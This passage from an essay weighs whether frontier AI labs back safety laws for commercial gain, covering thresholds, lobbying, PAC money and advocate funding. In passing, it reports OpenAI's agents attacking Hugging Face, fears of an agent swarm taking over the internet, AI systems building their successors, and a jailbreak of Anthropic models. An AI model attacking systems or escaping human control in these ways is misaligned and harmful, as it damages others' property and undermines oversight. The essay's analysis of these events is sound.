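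New York's law shows how details can shift the burden from one group of rivals to another. PYMNTS reports that IBM and Meta objected to an early version as unworkable for small developers. Alex Bores, the assemblyman who sponsored it, replied that it covered only companies spending at least $100 million to train frontier models. That version also covered distilled models, which are trained on a larger model's output and can be a cheap way to compete with it. According to the Center for Data Innovation, the March 2026 amendments replaced both the $100 million floor and the coverage of distilled models with California's language.

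If the labs wanted New York's law to hold back cheap competitors, they lost one of the provisions most useful for doing so. The states' laws still differ, and the differences add to fixed costs. The trade association CCIA pointed out that New York's bill, before it was amended, required incident reports within 72 hours, while California allowed 15 days. A large company can more easily staff an office to handle several deadlines than one that has just passed $500 million in revenue. In *Toward a Federal Framework*, the think tank CSIS nonetheless sees the states converging on published safety frameworks, with bills in Michigan and Massachusetts as further examples.

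The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point, because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. This is notable because the institute generally favours free markets.

### Where the thresholds leave start-ups more exposed

The European law has no revenue test, and its computing threshold for the full duties is a tenth of California's. Suppose a developer can rent a chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second for $2 an hour. A training run at California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations would cost about $140 million, which few start-ups can afford. A run at the European threshold of 10²⁵ would cost about $14 million, which a well-funded start-up could manage. Both costs will fall as chips improve.

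This supports Sacks's prediction about the October draft bill, which used the lower threshold. But a fixed threshold can also miss capable models. *Beyond FLOPs* (2026) warns that more efficient training methods may make such thresholds less meaningful. A developer that trains an equally good model with a tenth of the computing power could be exempt from the full duties that its less efficient competitors must meet.

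Below the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold, EU law still requires developers of general-purpose models to document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers who release a model under a free and open licence are exempt from much of the documentation, but they lose that exemption if the model crosses the threshold. Open developers therefore have more to lose from crossing it than closed labs do.

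Most start-ups that use AI do not train a model of this size. They adapt someone else's model or pay a lab for access to one. California's definition of a frontier developer appears to exclude them, because it depends on the computing power that the developer itself used or intends to use. Many of these start-ups are also the labs' customers, so a rule that drove them out of business would reduce the labs' sales.

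A review before release would burden companies by delaying their sales. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would forbid companies to deploy a covered model unless they took part in a Department of Energy testing programme, with fines of at least $1 million a day. If testing took two months and a model stayed competitive for a year, a company of any size would lose a sixth of the model's selling time. In that respect a delay would affect large and small companies more equally than a fixed fee, and the biggest seller would lose the most money.

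An established lab can keep selling its previous model while it waits for pre-release review, but a start-up with no other product has to pay its staff and suppliers out of savings. At $5 million a month, a two-month wait would cost the start-up $10 million, and a queue at the testing agency would lengthen the wait. Of the measures in the table, pre-release review most strongly supports the claim that safety rules hurt new competitors, at least those that can afford to train a model above the threshold. A revenue exemption would help them, but it would also allow some models to be released untested.

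### Large labs and open-weight rivals

A frontier lab may worry less about small developers than about the other large labs, which compete for the same customers. A fixed cost of a few million dollars would make no difference to any of the large labs, but a rule could still favour one over another if their practices differ. California's legislature found that the major developers had already adopted risk frameworks voluntarily, but that not all developers reported consistently enough. A lab that already publishes detailed reports can support a law requiring them because complying would add little cost, while a competitor that has kept its methods private would have to change its practices. Such a law resembles Salop and Scheffman's product standard, and it would also give the public more information about the lab that had disclosed least.

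Cheap open-weight models, many of them Chinese, may be a more serious commercial threat. *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* (Stokel-Walker, 17 November 2026) notes that the big American labs are warning about risk just as these models erode their commercial edge. On this view, safety legislation could become a convenient way to control the market, and it matters a great deal who writes it.

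The timing suggests a commercial motive, but the requests for regulation came before the new competition. Sam Altman asked the Senate for a licensing agency in May 2023. R Street Institute's example of new competition is R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. A company could still have a commercial motive today, since it can find new reasons to want an old policy.

A better reply is that the existing laws do little to raise these rivals' costs. DeepSeek reported that V3, the model from which it built R1, used 37 billion parameters for each token, or piece of text, and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb, which is six times the product of those two numbers, training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. That is a third of the European threshold for the full duties and about a thirtieth of California's. Open-weight models have grown since, and some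 may now exceed one or both thresholds. Even then, a developer with revenue below $500 million would have to file only the basic report and the incident reports in California.

Once a developer has published a model's weights, many companies can run it for customers, and competition among them pushes the price toward the cost of the computing. A fixed duty on the original developer does not raise that cost (ΔMC is zero in Salop and Scheffman's condition), so the labs gain nothing unless the duty discourages the developer from publishing its next model. If the rule binds American labs and foreign developers ignore it, the American labs end up worse off.

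A rule would hurt open-weight competitors only if it reached the companies that host the models or the businesses that use them. It might require hosts to monitor every user, or bar businesses from using a model that had not passed an American test. It might also make developers responsible for what strangers do with a model after downloading it, while closed labs have much more control over how their models are used. Each of these provisions could have a real safety purpose, since users can remove an open model's safeguards. But they are also the provisions that would benefit closed labs most, so a lab that asks for one should have to show that a rule less harmful to competitors would not work.

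Scheffman learned early in his career not to rely on what companies say about their rivals. As an economist at the Federal Trade Commission, he worked on a case accusing the major oil companies of buying up crude oil to squeeze independent petrol sellers. In their documents, the companies worried about the independents and hinted at ways to shut them out. But the theory did not fit the facts, since the independents were gaining market share, partly because the majors were selling them more and more of their surplus. Similarly, a memo in which a lab's executives worried about Chinese models would be weaker evidence that a safety rule hurt competitors than a fall in those models' market share after the rule took effect. Even that fall would show only that the rule had burdened competitors unequally, which is not enough to prove capture.

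### Permission to cooperate

In July 2026 Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff proposed an antitrust exemption that would let AI companies cooperate on safety. Unlike the laws above, the exemption would impose no costs on anyone. But it would allow agreements between competitors that antitrust law might otherwise forbid, and companies could use those agreements to compete less with each other.

Suppose two labs each plan to spend $10 billion on a new model, mainly to avoid falling behind the other. If they agree to wait a year, each postpones the expense without losing customers to the other, but their customers wait longer for a better product. The agreement may give safety researchers a year to catch up, but the labs would have a reason to want it even if AI were harmless.

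Salop and Scheffman show that an industry can profit even from a cost that falls equally on all its members. This requires barriers that keep newcomers out, customers who buy almost as much when prices rise, and a cost that makes expansion expensive without adding much to the cost of existing output. An agreed ceiling on capability would act like an extreme version of such a cost, because it would prevent a lab from developing more capable models without affecting its current business. But the labs lack the necessary barriers to entry as long as open-weight developers can stay outside the agreement.

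The labs might then use the exemption against outsiders. In the antitrust case Klor's v. Broadway-Hale, a small retailer accused a larger competitor of persuading suppliers not to sell to it. AI companies could similarly agree to buy chips or computing time only from suppliers that turned away developers who had not signed their safety agreement. An exemption limited to sharing test results, incident reports and methods of preventing harm would not allow this, but one that covered release dates or dealings with suppliers might. That broader exemption could harm competition more than any of the disclosure laws.

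## Whether frontier labs act like bootleggers

A law can raise competitors' costs even if a lab supported it for other reasons. Calling a lab a bootlegger is a claim about its motive, which outsiders can't observe directly. They can look at which bills the lab supports, which clauses it tries to change, where its money goes, and what it gives up when no law requires it to.

### Four explanations and what each predicts

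If frontier labs are bootleggers, they should support rules that cost their competitors more than they cost the labs, and oppose exemptions for those competitors. They should also lose interest in a bill once legislators remove that advantage.

A lab that sincerely fears its own technology should care most about whether a rule reduces the danger. It should accept a version that gives it no commercial advantage, and sometimes one that hurts it.

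Some companies support a mild law because they fear a harsher one. Suppose a lab sees a 30% chance that Congress will pass a law costing it $2 billion, and can lower that chance to 20% by supporting a weaker law that costs it $10 million. Its expected cost from the harsher law falls by $200 million, for a net gain of $190 million, even if every competitor pays the same $10 million. Such a lab has no reason to object to exemptions for start-ups, but it is likely to fight strict provisions and to support regulation more strongly after a scandal.

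A lab might also want a reputation for caution. Amodei gives some evidence that this is valuable. He writes that many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies then become "much more interested" in the practice, and he sees a similar effect among customers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, worries that some candidates may praise such practices because Anthropic hires people who fit its culture. But a lab can get this reputation just by being seen to support a law, even if the law doesn't pass.

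| Choice facing the lab | Bootlegger | Sincere concern | Heading off harsher rules | Reputation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exempting small competitors | Resists | Accepts if the danger is small | Indifferent | Accepts |
| Making a mild bill stricter | Supports if competitors suffer more | Supports if it reduces danger | Opposes | Depends on the audience |
| Keeping liability alongside the rule | Prefers protection from lawsuits | Keeps it | Prefers protection from lawsuits | Keeps it if people notice |
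| Backing a strict bill that will probably fail | Little effort | Some effort | Avoids it | Backs it publicly |
| Restraint that no competitor matches | Refuses | Sometimes accepts | Accepts under threat | Accepts if visible |

Support for a mild transparency law is weak evidence because it is consistent with all four explanations. Calls for federal law are also weak evidence at the moment. According to ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), President Trump has dismissed talk of AI's risks to humanity as a "HOAX" designed to help China. A lab can endorse a strict federal law with little risk if it doesn't expect one to pass. Labs' positions on state bills that were close to passing are better evidence.

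### What the companies said about the bills

In 2024, California came close to enacting a much stricter law than SB 53. Under SB 1047, developers of models costing more than $100 million to train would have had to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm, and the state could have sued them. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September.

The table draws mainly on letters and public statements from the companies and their leaders. "Unclear" means a company has not made its own position plain. Trade associations often oppose bills on their members' behalf, which lets a company avoid taking a position in its own name. The last column covers federal rules in general because the companies have mostly addressed proposals rather than a particular bill.

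| Company | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) | New York's RAISE Act | Federal rules in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Sought amendments, then cautiously favourable | Supported | Criticised an early version, later supported | Wants mandatory tests, audits and power to block releases |
| OpenAI | Opposed | Opposed; in 2026 asked the state to toughen it | Welcomed it once signed | Wants shared limits on capability |
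| Google | Opposed | Unclear | Unclear | Endorses a global pact on human control |
| Meta | Opposed | Called it a positive step once signed | Objected to an early version | Unclear |
| xAI | Elon Musk supported it | Unclear | Unclear | Musk backed the direction of Amodei's September plan |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Opposed | Criticised it as bad for start-ups | Its founders fund a campaign against the sponsor | That campaign wants light national rules that override state laws |

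In a July 2024 letter on SB 1047, Anthropic asked legislators to weaken the bill by dropping a proposed state agency for frontier models and limiting the state's power to penalise a company before any harm had occurred. After legislators made several of these changes, Amodei wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though he was not certain. A company seeking a barrier to entry would probably have wanted to keep the agency, so Anthropic's requests look more like an attempt to avoid strict regulation. But a company sincerely concerned about safety could also have thought the agency unworkable.

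SB 53 is a better test of the bootlegger explanation. Anthropic endorsed the bill in September 2025, days before it passed. By then it already exempted companies with revenue below $500 million from its main duties. Anthropic said the law would create a level playing field by making disclosure compulsory. This would put pressure on other large labs, which may have been part of the appeal, but the bill did little to keep out start-ups. In June 2025, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark had complained that New York's RAISE Act could impose large fines on smaller companies for technical violations. The bill's sponsor, Alex Bores, denied that it covered them. Clark may have misread the bill, but a bootlegger would not normally object to a rule because it might hurt small competitors.

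Anthropic has since asked for more regulation. Amodei writes that the company helped pass SB 53, RAISE and Illinois's SB 315, and that it is now time for binding rules modelled on those of the Federal Aviation Administration, which tests and certifies aircraft. This escalation makes sense if he thinks the danger has grown, but Anthropic has also become much richer over the same period, so it can now afford to comply with rules that would once have been a burden.

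OpenAI's record is harder to reconcile with Andreessen's account of the labs. Altman asked the Senate for a licensing agency in 2023, but OpenAI opposed a binding law that California came close to passing a year later. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, wrote to the bill's author that the law would slow innovation and that safety rules for frontier models should come from the federal government. On SB 53, OpenAI asked California to treat companies as compliant if they had signed a comparable European code or a federal safety agreement. This would have suited a company that had already signed such agreements. But a bootlegger usually wants more duties imposed on everyone else, and OpenAI was trying to reduce its own.

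A defender of the bootlegger explanation could reply that SB 1047 was the wrong kind of rule for a bootlegger to support, because it would have exposed OpenAI to lawsuits without giving it official approval to operate, as a licence would. This is a fair point, but it leaves Altman's testimony as the main evidence that OpenAI wanted a barrier, and testifying commits a company to less than supporting a bill that might pass.

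Google and Meta also opposed SB 1047. Meta was mainly concerned that developers of open models might be held responsible for what other people did with those models. Musk, by contrast, called the bill a "tough call" but said California should probably pass it. He had been warning about AI for years, but he also had a commercial reason to support a law that might slow OpenAI, because his company xAI was trying to catch up with it.

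### Where the money went

According to the Arkansas disclosure records, liquor stores paid to keep their competitors out. In the 2026 midterm elections, people and companies with a stake in AI funded campaigns on both sides of the regulation debate.

Leading the Future, which supports light regulation and a single national rulebook, launched in August 2025 with about $100 million. It is a network of super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) lists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz as donors of $25 million each, with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna among the other large donors. Gizmodo's *There's an AI Industry Civil War Brewing in D.C* also names the AI search company Perplexity and Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the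 software company Palantir, as donors.

Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman, organised the rival network, Public First, which wants stronger safeguards. Anthropic gave $20 million to an associated group, Public First Action, in February 2026, and *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group* (Reuters, 2026) reported a second $20 million in July. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) notes that Anthropic barred its money from being used on elections. Amodei separately gave $1 million of his own money to a super PAC that favours regulation (Baeza Garcia, *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC*, 2026).

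AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 congressional seats. Sledge counts $50.7 million from the two networks in the primaries, including $21.3 million on a single candidate, Bores, who was running in New York's 12th District. Stan puts the total for that race slightly higher, with Leading the Future spending more than $8.1 million against Bores and Public First spending about $15 million for him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result was hardly a defeat for regulation.

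Both networks then became more cautious. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly on safe seats. The most it spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million to support Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost to an opponent who called her "Data Center Darline." Most Republicans whom either network supported in close races also lost. Leading the Future finished with just over $20 million left. Altman had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

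Anthropic's $40 million fits the bootlegger model in one respect, since Anthropic is paying a group that makes a moral case for rules the company wants. But the sum is only about 0.06% of the $65 billion in annual revenue that Kahn expects for Anthropic. Sincere concern, a wish to impress staff, or a small advantage over competitors could each justify spending that much.

Brockman's donations are more revealing. If OpenAI's leaders wanted to use safety laws to keep out competitors, it would be odd for its president to fund the main campaign against such laws. He gave as an individual and may disagree with colleagues, but his donations fit better with a wish for weak rules, or for national rules that replace stricter state ones.

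Federal lobbying involves much less money. According to digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, a Norwegian summary of a Financial Times report, Anthropic nearly tripled its spending to $3.53 million in the first half of 2026, and OpenAI nearly doubled its spending to $2.22 million. Google spent about $6.5 million and Microsoft about $5 million, roughly the same as in earlier years. *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026) reports that the two labs spent a combined $3.17 million in the second quarter, a record, and that Anthropic alone outspent the chipmaker Nvidia that quarter.

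POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) describes another spike in the third quarter. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta spent $5.9 million that quarter, the most of any big technology company. American disclosure reports list the bills and subjects that lobbyists discussed but need not state which side they took. The totals therefore show that the labs want influence, but not whether they want more or less regulation. The Financial Times report describes the companies as trying to limit regulation and influence rules on data centres and advanced models.

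### The calls for limits in autumn 2026

In his September essay, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI systems had begun doing much of the work of building their successors, which could make progress too fast for people to understand or control. The second was his fear that more capable systems would repeat July's attack by OpenAI's agents. He wrote that within 6 to 12 months, a similar swarm might be able to take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

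He thought the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because researchers could not have learned much from the weak models of the time. He now believes that an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk. Under pacing, labs would keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe and let outsiders confirm it.

Other companies soon responded. Altman agreed within hours, and Musk and Hassabis supported the general direction (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). On 21 September OpenAI released proposals for international standards, including ways to track AI systems that pursue aims their makers did not intend. *OpenAI proposes new ways to track AI misalignment risks* (Curi, 2026) connects the proposals to recent talks between the United States and China. OpenAI wanted the United States to lead the effort (eNCA, 2026, *OpenAI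 calls for US to lead global effort on AI standards*). On 23 September Altman told the UN Security Council that no level of catastrophic AI risk was acceptable and that OpenAI would slow down (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*).

On 29 September the labs signed a voluntary accord at the White House to police themselves. A company that wanted to avoid binding rules would like such an accord, because legislators can cite it as a reason to wait. But in November Amodei asked for binding rules. In his second essay, he asks for risk assessments, outside testing, and a speed limit on AI systems that build their successors.

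The details of that proposal matter more for judging motive than its general aim. In passages that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei says that a federal law should mostly set a minimum that states are free to exceed, and that complying with it should not protect AI companies from lawsuits. In Yandle's account of pollution law, national industries wanted the opposite. Erickson had complained that the September essay did not ask for product liability. The November essay doesn't propose new liability, but it defends existing liability.

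Altman and Brockman published their own proposal the same day. OpenAI acknowledges that competition drives progress and helps prevent a concentration of power, but argues that people might not be able to control a system far beyond their understanding, even if it were built perfectly. OpenAI calls its proposed ceilings "evolving limits", which Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on learning and technology, dismissed as a fancy way of saying there are no limits. He has a point, because such limits could rise as fast as the labs want.

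Google DeepMind's contribution was even shorter. Hassabis endorsed the British prime minister's call for a pact to keep humans in control and said he looked forward to working with governments "to get this balance right". Almost any company could agree to that, so his statement is poor evidence for any of the four explanations.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested measuring progress toward the limits by "loss", which is how badly a model predicts text as it learns to do so in pretraining. He proposed that each lab promise not to pass a given loss until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss figures and offered to collaborate, but objected that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later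 training that teaches a model to solve problems and write code. He also thought that labs could game the measure and that it would push them to do more reinforcement learning.

A lab could choose a measure out of self-interest. A limit on loss would first constrain the lab whose models predict text best, and would favour a lab that relied more on later training. But outsiders can check Kaplan's objections without knowing which labs these are, and the objection that loss ignores a whole stage of training seems correct.

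### A cartel, or fear of a race

Critics say the labs want an agreement to compete less, while the labs say they fear a race that none of them can stop alone. Either motive can lead a company to ask for the same agreement.

Suppose two labs can each race or slow down. A lab that races while the other slows down takes $5 billion in business from it. Each lab that races also adds one percentage point to the chance of a disaster that would cost each lab $200 billion, which adds $2 billion to each lab's expected loss. A lab that races alone can therefore expect to gain $3 billion, while the other can expect to lose $7 billion. If both race, neither takes business from the other, and each can expect to lose $4 billion. Each lab does better by racing whatever the other does, but both would be better off if they slowed down together.

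If AI is harmless, the labs may still want the agreement because it lets them postpone spending, as in the earlier example of two labs that each planned a $10 billion model. The public then waits longer for better products, even though there was no disaster to prevent.

Some evidence supports the cartel reading. Gold reports that the labs have lobbied on antitrust, and OpenAI representatives told reporters that they had talked with Anthropic and Google about pausing development. The labs' leaders also have money at stake. Karpf notes that Anthropic was preparing to go public and boasting of a potential market of $30 trillion. A slowdown that preserved a company's lead would benefit that company. ABC News reports a related suspicion that both labs were presenting themselves as cautious market leaders just when they needed new investors.

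A cartel gives its members no reason to hold back alone, because each member profits from the restraint of the others. Anthropic committed to outside evaluators before any other company had to accept them. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how much of the company's research is done by AI, how well the company oversees its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. In November Amodei disclosed that the company had pushed back its release schedule and delayed pretraining its next model by six weeks.

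That delay could be expensive. If the next model would raise Anthropic's revenue by a tenth, a six-week wait would postpone about $750 million in sales, more than the ten start-ups in the earlier example sold in a year. Anthropic might have had other reasons to wait, such as a shortage of chips, and only its staff know how much the delay cost. Published measurements can also serve either safety or profit, because an agreement to slow down for either purpose needs a way for each lab to check that the others are complying.

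The views of staff are some evidence that the fear is sincere. VandeHei and Allen report that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believe their companies can no longer safely release their most powerful internal models. Many of these employees presumably own shares and would profit from a cartel too, but they could do so without believing the models were dangerous. Some also want to stop training new models entirely, which seems unlikely to protect the value of their shares. In September an Anthropic engineer, Jacob Coxon, resigned and called for a pause.

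A lab motivated by fear should accept an agreement that lacks the commercial benefits. For example, a government agency could set the pace and check compliance, and the labs could share safety results but not discuss prices, customers or release plans with each other. Amodei's request that the government be able to block training and releases is compatible with such an agreement. If the labs insisted on setting the pace among themselves, it would be more plausible that they were acting as a cartel.

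### What Anthropic's stance has cost it in Washington

Anthropic has had a worse relationship with the Trump administration than its main competitors, and Sacks's accusations were only part of it. In February 2026 the company refused to let the Defense Department, which had given it a contract worth up to $200 million, use its Claude models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the department labelled the company a risk to military supply chains. Anthropic challenged the decision in court. Although the dispute was about the use of its models rather than legislation, it shows that the company would accept a serious loss to keep a limit it had set.

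A few months later, the government imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models after Amazon reported a "jailbreak", a way to trick a model into ignoring its safeguards. The government lifted the controls after Anthropic added more safeguards. OpenAI also had to negotiate before releasing GPT-5.6, but Altman called the process "very productive" (Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation*).

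The export controls were not necessarily punishment for Anthropic's politics. A source told Axios that they might have been unnecessary if companies and officials had already agreed on how to grade the severity of jailbreaks. OpenAI also had the advantage of going second. But these episodes make it hard to believe Anthropic had captured the federal government by the summer of 2026. It may still have hoped to do so under a friendlier administration, and a public quarrel with Trump may have helped it appeal to some recruits and customers.

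### The evidence lab by lab

Andreessen treats the big AI companies as a group that wants regulation, but the three largest companies in the table (OpenAI, Google and Meta) all opposed SB 1047 when it was on the governor's desk.

Anthropic's record counts against the simplest bootlegger explanation. The lab accepted an exemption for small companies, and it defends lawsuits and state laws that could hurt it. Its requests in 2024 looked like an attempt to head off strict rules, but Amodei now asks for far more than Congress seems likely to pass, which doesn't fit that explanation well. Sincere concern is much harder to distinguish from a desire for a good reputation, because either motive would lead to visible sacrifices, and Amodei openly says that Anthropic's responsible practices help it recruit. A sacrifice that its staff and customers disliked, or never heard about, would be better evidence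 of sincerity.

OpenAI's opposition to state bills and Brockman's donations count against the idea that it has consistently sought barriers to entry. A desire to head off harsher rules explains more of its conduct, including its preference for federal and international arrangements over state ones. OpenAI asked California for a tougher law only after its agents had attacked Hugging Face. It may have been trying to limit the political damage, or it may have learned from the attack that its systems were more dangerous than it had thought. Whether Brockman keeps funding opponents of regulation after signing a call for limits should help distinguish these explanations.

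Google has opposed one strict bill and endorsed one vague principle. It may have wanted to avoid harsh rules or to look responsible without committing to much, but two positions are too few to rule out most other explanations. Meta has mostly resisted regulation, so the charge that labs demand safety rules to protect themselves barely applies to it. Musk's support for SB 1047 fits both his long-standing fears about AI and xAI's interest in slowing OpenAI, and xAI has taken too few clear positions since to tell which mattered more.

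Andreessen Horowitz, an investor rather than a lab, takes a position consistent with its investments. Its claim that SB 53 would squeeze out start-ups is hard to reconcile with the law's exemption for companies earning less than $500 million. But the firm may sincerely believe that regulation will later spread to small companies.

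## Whether safety advocates act like Baptists

Accelerationists think safety advocates give the labs moral cover. The R Street Institute calls worries about AI safety "the moral and political justification" for the leading companies' rent-seeking.

Safety advocates may differ in whether they act like Baptists. It depends on whether they want the same rules as the labs, whether they rely on the labs for money or jobs, and whether the rules would fail without their support. A group that depends on a lab's funding could still campaign for a law the lab opposes, and a fully independent group could still give a lab the argument it needs to get the rules it wants.

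### From disclosure laws to a full stop

Some advocates support rules that an AI lab also supports. The advocacy group Encode co-sponsored SB 53, the California disclosure law that Anthropic endorsed. Anthropic also gave $40 million to Public First Action, which campaigns for stronger safeguards.

Research groups such as METR and Redwood Research mostly test AI models and study how to control them. Amodei wants a law requiring outside evaluation, which would give such groups more work and influence. An evaluator that backed the law for that reason would be a bootlegger in Yandle's sense, even if it were a non-profit.

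Other advocates want much more than any lab has offered. PauseAI campaigns to halt development of the most powerful systems. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has worked on AI risk for more than two decades, wants governments to agree to stop the AI race altogether.

### A lawsuit against the supposed bootleggers

On 12 November 2026, four non-profits asked a San Francisco court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business from developing or deploying new models. The plaintiffs are the consumer group Public Citizen, Heat Initiative, the Irreplaceable Education Fund and the Alliance for Secure AI. They accuse the companies of breaking California's unfair competition law by endangering public health and interfering with property such as computer systems (Swenson, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026)). The practices they call unlawful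 include developing superintelligence and having AI systems improve themselves, and no court had ruled on the claims by 13 November (Bot Mutiny, *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026)). Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026) says the companies' systems "proliferate bioweapons and cyberattacks".

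Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) uses the labs' credibility against them, whereas in the accelerationist account advocates lend their credibility to the labs. It quotes Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25% chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" and cites Anthropic's admission to investors that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe. "Unfortunately, Defendants are not wrong," the plaintiffs write. A lab that exaggerated the danger to win a favourable law would also give evidence to people who want to shut it down.

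The freeze the plaintiffs seek would not help the labs much either. It would stop five leading developers but not companies outside the lawsuit, including Chinese developers of open-weight models.

A defender of the theory could reply that bootleggers and Baptists need not like each other, but even the anti-smoking campaigners and the tobacco companies ended up with the same rules, whereas a freeze differs from the testing law Anthropic wants. A better reply is that extreme demands make a lab's own proposal look moderate, so a legislator who worries that a court might freeze the industry may settle for Amodei's tests. That is possible, but the same reasoning would count every opponent of the labs as their ally, so the argument needs evidence that legislators reacted this way.

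Accelerationists could also say they meant only the advocates who work closely with lawmakers, not groups like Public Citizen. That claim is reasonable, but narrower than the claim that the safety movement gives the labs moral cover.

### Where advocates fit among Yandle's coalitions

Yandle and Smith distinguish coalitions by whether the bootleggers and Baptists work separately, work together openly, share a spokesperson or follow a political leader. Only some AI safety advocates fit the Baptist role.

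| Advocates | What they seek | Relation to the labs | Nearest type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public First Action | Stronger safeguards | Anthropic funds it | Cooperative |
| Encode, on SB 53 | Published safety frameworks | Anthropic backed the same bill | Non-cooperative, unless they planned it together |
| METR and Redwood Research | Evidence about models | Labs give them access | None, unless they campaign for mandatory audits |
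| PauseAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute | A halt | No lab in the disputes above wants a full halt | None |
| Public Citizen and its co-plaintiffs | A court-ordered freeze | They are suing the labs | None |

The covert type fits a lab better than it fits any advocate, as in Yandle's suspicions about Altman. The state legislators who negotiated with both labs and advocates over AI bills come closest to the coordinated type, but sponsors of most bills seek support from all sides.

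### Money, shares and jobs

Much of the money for AI safety work comes from Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker known until 2025 as Open Philanthropy. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, says that Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna supplied most of its $7 billion, and calls the grant-maker a favourite of Anthropic's executives. It directed more than $1 billion in 2025, according to Berger (2026) in *2025 Letter from the CEO*, but that total covers all its causes, not just AI.

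Moskovitz was also an early investor in Anthropic. So was FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange founded by Sam Bankman-Fried, who funded several projects to reduce AI risk. Fortune (2025) reports that FTX invested $500 million in Anthropic. After the exchange collapsed, the stake brought in $884 million to repay FTX's customers.

Staff also move between the funders and the labs. Holden Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy, sat on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021 and later joined Anthropic, where his wife, Daniela Amodei, is president. Another employee, who eventually led Open Philanthropy's team studying what was at stake in advanced AI, also left for Anthropic after more than six years. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, this employee says they speak for neither organisation but showed the post to both communications teams before publishing it.

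These connections can make an investigator appear to have a conflict of interest. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI brought in Redwood Research as one of two outside investigators. Redwood runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient (Stan, 2026, *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*), so money from an early investor in Anthropic was supporting an inquiry into Anthropic's main competitor. However, OpenAI itself chose Redwood, and there is no sign that the funding affected Redwood's findings.

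The financial ties will probably become closer. Smith reports an estimate that AI companies' planned stock-market listings will create $370 billion in philanthropic assets. Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, projects that the new wealth will add about $40 billion a year to American giving. Stan worries that independent scrutiny of the labs will then depend on their share prices.

Suppose a foundation holds $2 billion of a lab's shares and gives away 5% of their value each year. A strict law that cut the share price by 30% would reduce the foundation's annual grants from $100 million to $70 million. Its grantees would therefore have a reason to prefer a more lenient law. Selling the shares would remove that incentive, but Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that buyers have struggled to find Anthropic employees willing to sell.

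Coefficient has responded partly by finding more donors. Tuna told Stanford PACS that over $200 million of its 2025 giving came from people other than her and Moskovitz, and that the new name reflected its change into an organisation with many donors. This makes Coefficient less dependent on the couple, but it will become more dependent on Anthropic if many of the new donors work there. Recipients also remember being asked to return grants after FTX went bankrupt. Transformer quotes a reassurance that gifts from shares that employees had legitimately earned would not carry that risk, even if the AI industry collapsed. That reassurance doesn't address the danger that the money would influence recipients.

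Some of the sharpest criticism of these arrangements comes from inside the safety movement. Some donors have had a policy of investing in AI companies and spending the profits on safety. Critics say that investing looks like an endorsement and makes it socially harder to criticize the company later. Others object that young advocates treat a policy job at a lab as a good career step, when campaigners in most industries would see it as joining the lobbyists. They argue that, as a result, legislators scrutinize the labs' proposals less than they would an oil company's. They also oppose using a lab's voluntary safety policy as the first draft of a law, because the company has already chosen which options to include. Many of these critics want stricter rules and complain that the labs' influence makes regulation too weak.

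### What corporate gifts did to federal rules

A financial tie shows only that influence is possible. In *Hall of Mirrors*, Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues (2021) looked for the effects of such ties in other industries. American agencies must publish most proposed rules and consider public comments before finalising them. If a charity with no obvious stake agrees with a company's comment, an official may give the comment more weight, unaware that the company funds the charity.

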